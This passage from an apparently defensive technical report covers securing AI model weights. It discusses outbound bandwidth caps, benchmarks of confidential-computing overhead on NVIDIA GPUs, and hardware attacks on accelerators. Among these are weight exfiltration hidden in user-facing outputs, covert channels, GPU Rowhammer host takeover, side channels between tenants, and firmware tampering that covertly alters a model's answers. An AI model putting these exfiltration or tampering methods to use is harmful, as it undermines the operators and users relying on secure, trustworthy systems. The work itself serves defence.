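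The controls were still in place in August 2026, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report. Anthropic listed ten weight security controls and redacted its caveats on six. Readers cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits are among the six.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This reduces the number of routes out but does not limit how much data can leave through the permitted ones, and a company that serves the public has to permit a lot of outbound traffic.

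### When a model's output rivals its weights

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it does not hold.

A cap on outgoing data probably fails for a popular public service. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits. They assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which comes to 24 trillion bits a day. A cap just high enough for this traffic would let the whole uncompressed model out in 1.2 days.

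Inspecting outgoing data can slow the thief. In their scenario, the attacker already controls the server but has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers to fake accounts. They estimate that up to a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data and that up to 200,000 accounts could take part unnoticed. At those upper limits, the theft would take the following times.

| What each user receives daily | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
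|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. A thief using only text would then have about a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83% chance with it. The detection rate is a guess, and they acknowledge that a busier attacker would probably be easier to notice. The table is more useful for showing how much images, speech and video add. A company could keep the systems that generate those outside the enclave and let only text cross the boundary.

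Internal use is easier to fit under a cap on outgoing data, unless every token has to leave the enclave. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a large model outputs up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, six GPUs would fill a 1 Mbit/s link, and an enclave might hold thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by removing the model's reasoning before sending an answer, combining results, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out.

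*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter version of the same idea. A weaker model outside the enclave writes the full text and sends questions to the stronger model, which returns answers in a limited number of bits.

### Other exits

The formula assumes that all outgoing data passes through the cap. IAPS lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as ways out for stolen weights. Traffic on the management network therefore has to pass through the cap too, or the network has to stay entirely inside the building. A covert channel, such as radio signals from a chip, matters less for weights if it is slow. At 1,000 bits per second, sending 8 trillion bits would take about 250 years.

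Keeping each enclave in one building makes it easier to find and control every exit. If ten enclaves hold copies of the same model, an intruder in all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each, which would cut the time needed to steal the full set from 93 days to about nine. The owner should therefore divide one cap among all the enclaves rather than give each the full amount.

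The cap also doesn't stop someone from physically carrying data out. Brown and colleagues exclude this case, but a terabyte fits on a thumb-sized drive. The calculation is therefore useful only alongside the building rules in the SL5 draft, which include a two-person requirement and guarded entrances. Failed disks need the same care as working ones.

### The conflict with training across several sites

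Companies increasingly want to train a single model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together.

Training sends far more data between machines than answering questions does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each step of training a 671-billion-parameter model produces 1.342 terabytes of gradients. Sending one step's gradients over a 1 Mbit/s link would take about 124 days, while a training step normally takes around ten seconds.

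A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before exchanging updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters on two servers. Exchanging updates every 500 steps cut traffic between the servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

That is still too much for the cap. For the larger model, 500 steps would take about 83 minutes, and exchanging 1.342 terabytes in that time needs about 2.1 Gbit/s. At that speed, the model's weights, at one byte each, could leave in 42 minutes. The conflict is hard to avoid because a full update contains one number for every weight, so a link that can carry an update every hour can also carry the weights out in about an hour. Compressing the updates would allow a lower cap, but a thief can also compress the weights.

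A fast link that ran only between two enclaves would not lead directly to the outside, and each building could still cap the data rate of its other exits. But a state could tap the cable, so the link's security would depend on the encryption. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues forbids direct links between enclaves and lists as an open question whether even several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against such an attacker.

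Their speculative alternative is to exchange updates once a day on disks, which would meet the security requirement. One or two disks could hold an update of this size. But at ten seconds a step, each site would train alone for 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as in the DiLoCo test. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would still train well under those conditions.

### What the cap does not protect

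Small secrets can leave almost immediately. At 1 Mbit/s, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send, and ten pages describing a new training method take a quarter of a second.

The same link can carry about 3.6 million pages of plain text a day, so an intruder could take a great many users' private conversations in far less time than it would take to steal the model.

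The cap also does not stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Distillation is one of seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic (2026) covers in a report on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the attacker's model. At 5,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would pass through a 1 Mbit/s link in about 14 minutes.

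The cap has no effect on integrity, since an intruder can alter weights or results without sending anything out. It can also make availability worse, because an intruder who fills the link with junk data would block the model's answers, and a lower cap takes less data to fill.

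## What benchmarks show about the cost of protection

A bandwidth cap leaves the accelerators running at full speed, but confidential computing slows some of their work. Several teams have measured the slowdown by running the same AI model on the same hardware with confidential computing on and off. The losses range from almost nothing to more than half of the machine's output, depending mainly on the software and the kind of work.

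Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users together. Time to first token is how long a user waits for an answer to begin, and time per token is the gap between later tokens. The throughput losses below are percentages of the unprotected throughput, so a machine that produces 100 tokens per second normally and 80 with protection has lost 20%. Some papers would report this loss as 25% because they divide by the protected throughput.

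### Results on Blackwell

The most detailed measurements come from two 2026 studies of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, both with Intel TDX protecting the CPU. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200 GPUs and changed only the confidential mode between paired runs. Yin and Wang mainly used a server with eight B300s. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, which benefit from low overhead figures, but they report high ones too.

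| Study | GPUs | Model | Serving software | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | Standard | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Standard | 16 to 64 | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Modified | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Modified | 32 | 1.5% |
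| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Modified | 32 | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | Standard | 128 | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B | Standard | Not stated | 28% |

Yin and Wang report the largest slowdown for a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran 2.4 times slower when it served one request at a time. At the other extreme, GPT-OSS-120B lost only 1.1% of its performance when requests arrived slowly enough to leave the machine with spare capacity.

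An operator that needs the output of 10,000 accelerators would have to buy about 310 more if protection reduced their output by 3%, or about 5,400 more if the reduction were 35%.

### Computing time and transfer time

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication on a B300 and got 99.8% of the normal speed. Data copied from the CPU to the GPU has to go through encrypted staging buffers, and the copy speed fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second.

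Suppose one step of a job computes for time c and then transfers data for time t, so it normally takes c + t. If protection makes transfers five times slower and leaves computing speed unchanged, the step takes c + 5t, which is longer by a fraction 4t ÷ (c + t) of the original time.

If protection makes data transfers take five times as long but doesn't slow computation, its effect depends on how much data a workload moves. For a large model running a long computation, each step might take 99 milliseconds of computing and 1 millisecond of data transfer. Protection would lengthen that step from 100 to 104 milliseconds, or 4%. For a service that constantly moves data, computing and transfer might take 50 milliseconds each, and the step would go from 100 to 300 milliseconds.

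A faster chip increases the relative loss because it shortens c but not t. If c falls from 99 to 24 milliseconds, the same transfer lengthens the step by 16% instead of 4%. This fits Yin and Wang's results from running one workload on two Blackwell GPUs. The workload lost about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300, although the B300 also needed a newer version of the serving software.

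### The queue between the CPU and the GPU

Serving software normally hides transfer time by copying data for one step while the GPU computes another. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode largely prevents this. Copies made by one program run one at a time, even when the programmer has put them in separate streams meant to run in parallel. The program also has to wait for each copy to finish before it can do other work.

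One study traced almost all of a 26% performance loss in confidential mode to one operation in vLLM, a widely used serving program. At each step, vLLM set aside new memory for six small arrays and copied them to the GPU. Each copy took about 32 microseconds normally and 1,389 in confidential mode. Over the whole test, 1,138 of these copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

vLLM also prepares the next step while it is still copying out the results of the last one. On an unprotected B300, this saves about 3 milliseconds per step. On a protected one it costs about 4, because the copies queue anyway and vLLM still does the extra work of managing them. Turning the feature off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection, which recovered 57% of the gap. An unprotected machine with the feature off managed 4,153, so most of the remaining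 gap was the price of giving up the overlap.

Another fix, about 30 lines of code, moves the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program can continue. With 512 requests at once, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 without protection. This closed about half of the gap and brought throughput to 92% of normal. Yin and Wang say the fix recovers up to 92% of the gap, but their measurements don't support that. They also had to return the server before they could repeat the test.

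Asad and Grunseid found that each command telling the GPU to start a piece of work took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With a 9-billion-parameter model, vLLM sent about 185 of these commands per step, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them together (a CUDA graph). In a synthetic test, recording a whole step this way reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

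They also moved the copying of results to a separate thread, and conclude that software changes can reduce the loss on a single GPU from 35–39% to under 1%. The first figure comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and the second from one with 72 billion, which would probably have lost less even without the changes. But they also report that the changes cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection, so most of the improvement is probably real. Nemotron lost little even on standard software because its design requires each step to finish before the next begins, so there was no overlap between steps for protection to remove.

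With the standard software, protection increased the B200's energy use per token by about 29%. The GPU drew less power, 543 watts instead of 687, because it was often idle, but its token output fell by a larger proportion. This conflicts with Asad and Grunseid's statement that protection does not increase energy use.

*CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, reports that direct access to the virtual machine's memory, which would remove much of this bottleneck, was still not widely available commercially in October 2026.

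### Encrypted links between GPUs

Encrypting NVLink traffic adds overhead when a workload uses several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured bandwidth losses of 11% to 18% for direct transfers between B200s, and very small transfers took about four times as long. They report a 10% loss for all-reduce, the operation that adds up partial results across GPUs, but their listed speeds fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16%.

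The throughput lost to protection depends on how the operator divides the model. If the operator splits each layer across several GPUs, the GPUs have to combine their results at every layer. MiniMax-M2.7, split this way across pairs of GPUs, lost 9% of its throughput with prompts of 4,000 tokens and 14.5% with prompts of 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, run without splitting the attention calculation across GPUs, the loss fell from 11% to 2% as prompts grew longer.

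Protection also reduces performance more when answers are short. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs and a 1,024-token prompt, the loss was 14% for 256-token answers and about 1% to 4% for 2,048-token answers. Reading the prompt requires large exchanges between the GPUs, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

Yin and Wang tested which multi-GPU functions worked. In a confidential virtual machine with two B300s, the GPUs exchanged data directly at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times the speed of the path from the CPU. The links in the four-GPU virtual machines showed as healthy, but the team ran no computation on those machines, and a bug in the host's management software stopped the eight-GPU test. They did not test all-reduce or measure NVLink speeds with the protection off for comparison. Asad and Grunseid's results fill some of this gap, since they ran real models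 on all eight of their B200s.

### Hopper GPUs and CPUs

The usual claim that confidential computing slows workloads by a few percent dates from the previous generation of GPUs. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found average performance losses below 9%, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100. That model produced only 2.5 tokens per second, though, so the added time was small compared with the other work in each step, which took about 400 milliseconds.

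Later tests on Hopper show a wider range of losses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) also reports small losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger ones on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. Schambach and colleagues measured the largest on an H200 while testing EnclaveX, their system for checking each application separately.

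| Study | GPU | Model | Load | Throughput lost | Increase in time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 request at a time | 7% | 19% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various | 4% to 8% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral 7B | 10 requests per second | 15% | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B | 5 requests per second | 17% | 28% |
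| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 64 requests at once | About 39% falling to 26% | 38% falling to 11% with longer prompts |

Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for one request at a time and 35.0% for 64 at a time. A 62.8% loss of throughput would make each token take about 2.7 times as long, but their time per token rose by only 73.9%. They probably divided the drop in throughput by the lower throughput, measured with protection on, instead of the higher throughput without it. The losses in the table assume this. EnclaveX itself added no measurable overhead beyond that of confidential mode.

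Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of only 9% with the same Llama model on an H200. Schambach and colleagues used 8-bit weights and NVIDIA's optimised serving software, both of which shorten computing time, so the transfers would have taken up a larger share of each step.

An average loss can also fail to show when a server becomes overloaded. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-30B, throughput peaked at 32 simultaneous requests on the protected H100 and at about 40 on the unprotected one. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point for similar machines.

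Small models can also run on CPUs alone, which avoids sending data to a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel servers and found that TDX reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% on one processor. The reduction was 12% to 24% on two processors, partly because the link between them encrypts all traffic.

### Loading and swapping models

Loading a model moves all of its weights across the slow path. With vLLM's usual method, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load the 59-gibibyte GPT-OSS-120B. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that uses several secure channels in parallel and prepares them in advance. Both times were measured with protection on, so they don't show how much of the 287 seconds came from the protection and how much from an inefficient loader.

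*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a single H100 GPU that switched between three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so turning protection on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the GPU finished about half of the requests in time with protection and 70% without it. With an 80-second deadline, it finished more than 90% in both cases.

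These delays affect availability too, because a replacement machine has to load the model before it can serve users. Attestation adds little delay. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds for it, although they ran the verifier on the same host to avoid network delays.

### Training

Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model, in which every parameter is active at each step, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Protection lengthened each training step by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. It lengthened steps by 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters, which uses only some of them for each token. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs.

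With 8-bit arithmetic, the first model took 24% longer when protected. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to communication taking a larger share of each step when arithmetic is faster. But the unprotected 8-bit run was slightly slower than the unprotected 16-bit run, not faster as their explanation assumes, so the cause is unclear.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured much larger overheads in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. On four GPUs, training steps took on average 8.68 times as long as without protection. NVIDIA had not yet released the software for confidential training on several GPUs, so they imitated the encryption with their own programs. Their totals are a poor guide to current machines because Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware.

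Their explanation of how the overhead grows is still useful. In the usual method, each of n GPUs encrypts or decrypts data 4(n − 1) times for every exchange of gradients. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needed 142 exchanges per step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 1,704 of these operations per step. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

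No public benchmark appears to have measured confidential training across several servers, and a frontier model needs thousands. The overhead could be much higher than 13%. Asad and Grunseid point out that confidential mode blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so gradients have to pass through the CPUs of both servers. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, copying 10 gigabytes from one GPU to its CPU, and from the other server's CPU to its GPU, would take about 1.7 seconds, not counting the transfer between servers. Sending the same data directly over a 400-gigabit-per-second network link would take 0.2 seconds. Software could overlap some of this work or use more channels, but nobody has shown how much time that would save in a real training run.

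### NVIDIA's figures

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing on Blackwell at up to 98% of normal performance. It tested Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. The average loss over all 14 tests was 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary than 98%.

These results are close to Asad and Grunseid's for large models on modified software, and NVIDIA used similar modifications. They differ from Yin and Wang's because NVIDIA tested a much larger model and measured only steady operation, after the model had loaded. NVIDIA's baseline also omitted an optional setting for faster exchanges between GPUs, so the comparison does not show whether the unprotected server could have run faster.

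NVIDIA promises "full 8-GPU performance" for Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode. That mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, but data from the CPU still crosses an encrypted path. NVIDIA says the newer Rubin generation performs comparably to unencrypted models, but gives no figures.

A buyer can get a better estimate by testing the software and prompts it will use. The standard version of a serving program may not include the changes that produced the best results. Other security software also reduces performance. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which describes a system for keeping users' data apart, reports a total performance loss of up to 10.7% on an H100, of which about two percentage points came from the system itself.

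### Security, debugging and repairs

Speed tests don't check whether the protection works. For their tests, Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a machine. Schambach and colleagues skipped part of the attestation check because their Intel processors were pre-production models. Neither choice invalidates the timings, but a customer with strict rules would have refused to send secrets to either machine.

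Protection also makes faults harder to diagnose, because confidential mode disables the GPU's detailed timing tools. To find out where the time was going, Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a debug mode that slows the GPU further. One of their early tests measured a 16% performance loss, but the true figure was about 2%. The test was wrong because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state, which a reboot fixed.

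None of these studies measured the extra time engineers need to monitor a protected cluster, find a failing part or return a repaired server to service. That time could outweigh the loss of speed. If a training run stopped once a day and the missing tools added an hour to each diagnosis, the cluster would lose about 4% of its time, which is more than the slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight protected GPUs.

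## What attack experiments by software show

Researchers test isolation by trying to break it. In the following experiments, the attackers run code on the machine or change its firmware, without opening the server or touching its cables. Most start with permission to run ordinary programs on a GPU, which any cloud customer has.

### How reading memory can change it

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row dozens of times a second. Each time a program opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, an effect known as Rowhammer. The attacker never reads or writes the row that changes, so ordinary access controls don't prevent the attack.

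Rowhammer attacks on CPU memory are more than a decade old. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first one on a discrete GPU, the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card uses GDDR6 memory instead of HBM. The researchers tested four of its memory banks, about 1% of the total, and flipped eight bits. The easiest bit to flip needed about 12,300 activations of a nearby row between refreshes.

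The eight bit flips in the A6000 test were enough to ruin a model. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent that sets the weight's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Four other models did equally badly. Flips in the less important bits of a weight had almost no effect.

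The attacker in this experiment took turns with the victim on one GPU and had no special privileges. The attack depended on a memory-management library that immediately reuses freed memory, and on the GPU's error correction being off. The team had up to 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result. On average, eight attempts with a suitable flip reduced a model's accuracy by more than 99%.

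NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC). Giving each customer a whole GPU, as NVIDIA's confidential computing does, also prevents this attack, because two customers' data never share a memory bank.

### What ECC catches and what it costs

A common form of ECC adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits. Seven of the check bits each record whether a different group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the GPU reads the block, it recalculates these seven values, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit has flipped. Seven bits can form 128 patterns, which is enough to represent "no error" and an error in any one of 71 bits (the 64 data bits and the seven check bits).

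The eighth check bit records whether the whole block has an odd or even number of ones. One flip changes this, and a second flip changes it back. If the first seven check bits show an error and the eighth does not, two bits must have flipped. The memory cannot identify which two, so it reports the error as uncorrectable.

Three flips look like one because the eighth bit again does not match. The memory may then "repair" a fourth bit that was correct and return the result without warning. Random faults rarely flip three bits in one block, but an attacker can try to do so deliberately.

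On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and used about 6.5% of the memory. NVIDIA does not publish its ECC scheme. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the errors they caused that it uses 8 check bits for every 128 data bits. By the counting above, 128 data bits need 9 check bits to repair every single error and detect every double error, so either the inference is slightly wrong or some double errors go undetected.

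### From damaged models to control of the host

Three more GPU attacks appeared in 2026 before GPUThor. They did more than damage models. They targeted the page tables, which record what memory each program may use. The GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, so a bit flip there can give a program access to someone else's memory. The attackers then used the GPU to reach the CPU's memory and became administrators of the host, able to read data, change it or shut the machine down.

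Servers can restrict a device's access to CPU memory with a component called an IOMMU. Two of the three attacks worked only with the IOMMU off. The GPUThor paper by Lin and colleagues collects the following figures, which are all for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
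| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with ECC turned on |

The GPUThor team reports that its attack produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, but that figure compares a more vulnerable card, the A5000, with the A6000. On the same model of card the increase is about 7,200 times, which is still enough to weaken the protection ECC can give. In tests with ECC off, on four banks of each of four kinds of card, the attack produced 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within the 16-byte blocks that ECC is thought to protect.

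The team then turned ECC on and attacked four banks of an A6000. They caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one that it silently miscorrected, leaving a wrong value. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each killed every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If a cloud provider takes 18 minutes to restore the machine after each reset, the attack keeps it out of service almost a quarter of the time. The GPU also counts these errors, and after nine in one bank, which took 18 hours, the card qualified for replacement as defective. A dishonest owner could therefore use the attack to claim a new card.

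With ECC on, taking over the host required about four days of preparation and then less than two minutes. The attack using the silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, the attacker could also use detected errors, because the GPU kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. In this test the attacker had the GPU to itself and attacked the host rather than another customer, so renting out whole GPUs would not have prevented the attack.

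The team reported the results to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep the results private until 25 August, when it planned to issue a security notice. The team recommends stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row opens. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

Large AI clusters mostly use accelerators with HBM, and nobody in these studies flipped a bit in HBM from a GPU program. Newer server GPUs also limit a detected error to the program it affects, so attackers can do less damage by causing crashes. The results therefore apply most directly to workstation cards, including those in the cloud. The cloud provider that rented the team its A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards did not let customers turn on ECC.

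### Leaks of activity between tenants

To share a large GPU more safely, an operator can split it with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each customer their own computing units and part of the memory. This blocks GPUHammer for the same reason that giving each customer a whole GPU does. But *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that the partitions on one NVIDIA product still share a resource that leaks information.

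The GH200 joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU so closely that the GPU can use the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters record which blocks of CPU memory the GPU uses most, and the driver moves those blocks into GPU memory to speed up later access. All the MIG partitions share one set of counters and one driver. When one customer is busy, another customer's blocks move later than usual or not at all, and the second customer can measure this.

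The attacker needed only its own partition, without administrator rights. It could tell which of ten GPU programs a neighbour was running with 94% accuracy, provided the program used memory that the CPU had allocated. It recognised language models about 90% of the time and estimated how many tokens a model had processed to within 4.6 tokens on average, but it did not learn what any prompt contained. It also learned something about neighbours that used only the CPU.

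NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. They reply that their attack needs no shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, but the experiment still shows that MIG partitions share resources that matter for confidentiality. If each customer rented a whole machine, they would not share the counters or the driver.

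Information can also leak between separate GPUs. Two GPUs in one server usually reach the CPU's memory through the same memory controller. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), Song, Cao and colleagues had a program on one GPU repeatedly time its own reads from that memory. The reads slowed down when a model on the other GPU was moving a lot of data there.

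The slowdown depended more on how many different pages of memory the victim used than on how fast it moved data. At 4 gigabytes per second, a victim that kept reusing a small area had almost no effect on the attacker's reads, while one that used a large area slowed them by about 80 nanoseconds. The team suspected the IOMMU, which looks up each page in tables that are also in CPU memory. The slowdown disappeared when they switched off the IOMMU's address translation and returned when they switched it back on.

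A language model takes longer to write a longer answer, so the attacker could estimate an answer's length from how long the slowdown lasted, without sending the model any requests or seeing any answers. For five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, these estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). Some models also give much shorter answers when they refuse a request. For those models, the attacker could tell refusals from other answers with up to 95.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

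This is more revealing than it may sound, because a refusal suggests that the user asked for something forbidden. But the attack has substantial limits:

- It works on models that constantly move data to CPU memory, usually because they don't fit on the GPU. A common production setup, which moved data in short bursts, did not leak measurably.
- It failed on about a third of newly started models, mainly because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began.
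- It can't detect refusals from a model that refuses at length.

Song and colleagues tested two defences, and with either one the attacker could do no better than guess. The operator can place customers on different memory controllers, although a server may have only a few. The model's software can also access a similar number of memory pages at all times, so that the access pattern reveals nothing. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables performance counters to prevent leaks of this kind, but the attack uses only an ordinary timer.

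Both teams also showed that two cooperating programs could use these effects to send messages across the boundary. This could help an intruder who has a program on the victim's side but no network connection. The GH200 channel carried about 8,500 bits per second and the cross-GPU channel 20. Sending a 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds over the GH200 channel and 13 seconds over the cross-GPU channel. Sending a trillion one-byte weights would take about 30 years and over 12,000 years, respectively.

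### Leaks of content

Some attacks recover the data itself. The simplest uses memory that has not been cleared, a failure Guo and Tomlinson describe in their NIST draft. A program requests GPU memory and, before writing to it, looks for data the previous program left. The GPUThor paper cites earlier experiments that recovered rendered images and the outputs of machine-learning models this way, and one team recovered web pages from GPUs in 2014. The defence is to overwrite memory before anyone else can use it, as NVIDIA's confidential mode does.

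Another attack, TunnelS, copies a GPU's memory while a model is running. The attacker controls a modified GPU driver on another machine and uses spare capacity on the PCIe connection, so the model keeps working normally. Jain and colleagues repeated the attack against vLLM and rebuilt 16 layers of a Llama model, totaling 11 gigabytes, in about eight hours.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gets |
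|---|---|---|
| PAGE404 | A partition of the same GPU | Activity: which program runs and how much text it processes |
| Cross-GPU timing | Another GPU in the same server | Activity: the length of answers and some refusals |
| Leftover memory | A later job on the same GPU | Content: parts of images and model outputs |
| TunnelS | A modified GPU driver on another machine | Content: the weights |

The last row matters far more than the first two to a company guarding its weights. The difference is smaller for users, because the length and timing of their requests may be sensitive even if nobody can read the requests themselves.

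### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues repeated TunnelS to test a defence called CloakLM. HBM holds the weights unencrypted, and serving software normally stores a model's layers in order in large unbroken stretches, so a stolen copy of the memory is easy to interpret. CloakLM instead loads the layers in random order and spreads each one over scattered 2-megabyte pages. It can also reshuffle the pages while the model runs, and it fills the idle PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying memory.

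With CloakLM on, the share of the model's memory in unbroken stretches fell from over 90% to under 3%. The team could not rebuild even 64 megabytes of a model in the time that had previously yielded 11 gigabytes. They tried the memory pages in different orders until one gave a known correct answer, but 64 megabytes is 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

A better attacker would not try page orders at random, because every page still contains about a million readable 16-bit weights whose values may show which pages belong together. Brown and colleagues found an efficient way to undo a different rearrangement of weights for a single layer. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which also fairly describes their result.

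CloakLM needs about 300 lines of code and no new hardware. The team measured no slowdown in the model's individual steps, but shuffling the pages took 1.6 to 3 seconds. They suggest shuffling once every 1,000 steps. If a step takes 25 milliseconds and the model has to pause for a 1.6-second shuffle, this would add about 6% to the running time, so an operator should measure the slowdown before choosing how often to shuffle. The tests also ran on L40S cards, which use GDDR6 memory, though the paper describes it as HBM.

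CloakLM's biggest limit is its threat model, which assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can look up where each page went. Confidential computing assumes that the host is not trustworthy. The two could be combined, but CloakLM alone does not protect against a dishonest administrator or an attacker who has compromised the firmware.

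### Changing a model from below

In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated what such an attacker could do to a model's answers. NVIDIA was its partner, according to Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The team remotely changed a model's weights while it was running. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two results. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care.

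This integrity attack differs from GPUHammer because it changed particular answers and gave users no sign that anything was wrong. An operator would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong. A model that writes code might be a more useful target for an attacker. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a statement in Eclypsium's full report that a subtle change could make a model weaken security checks or choose unsafe software components.

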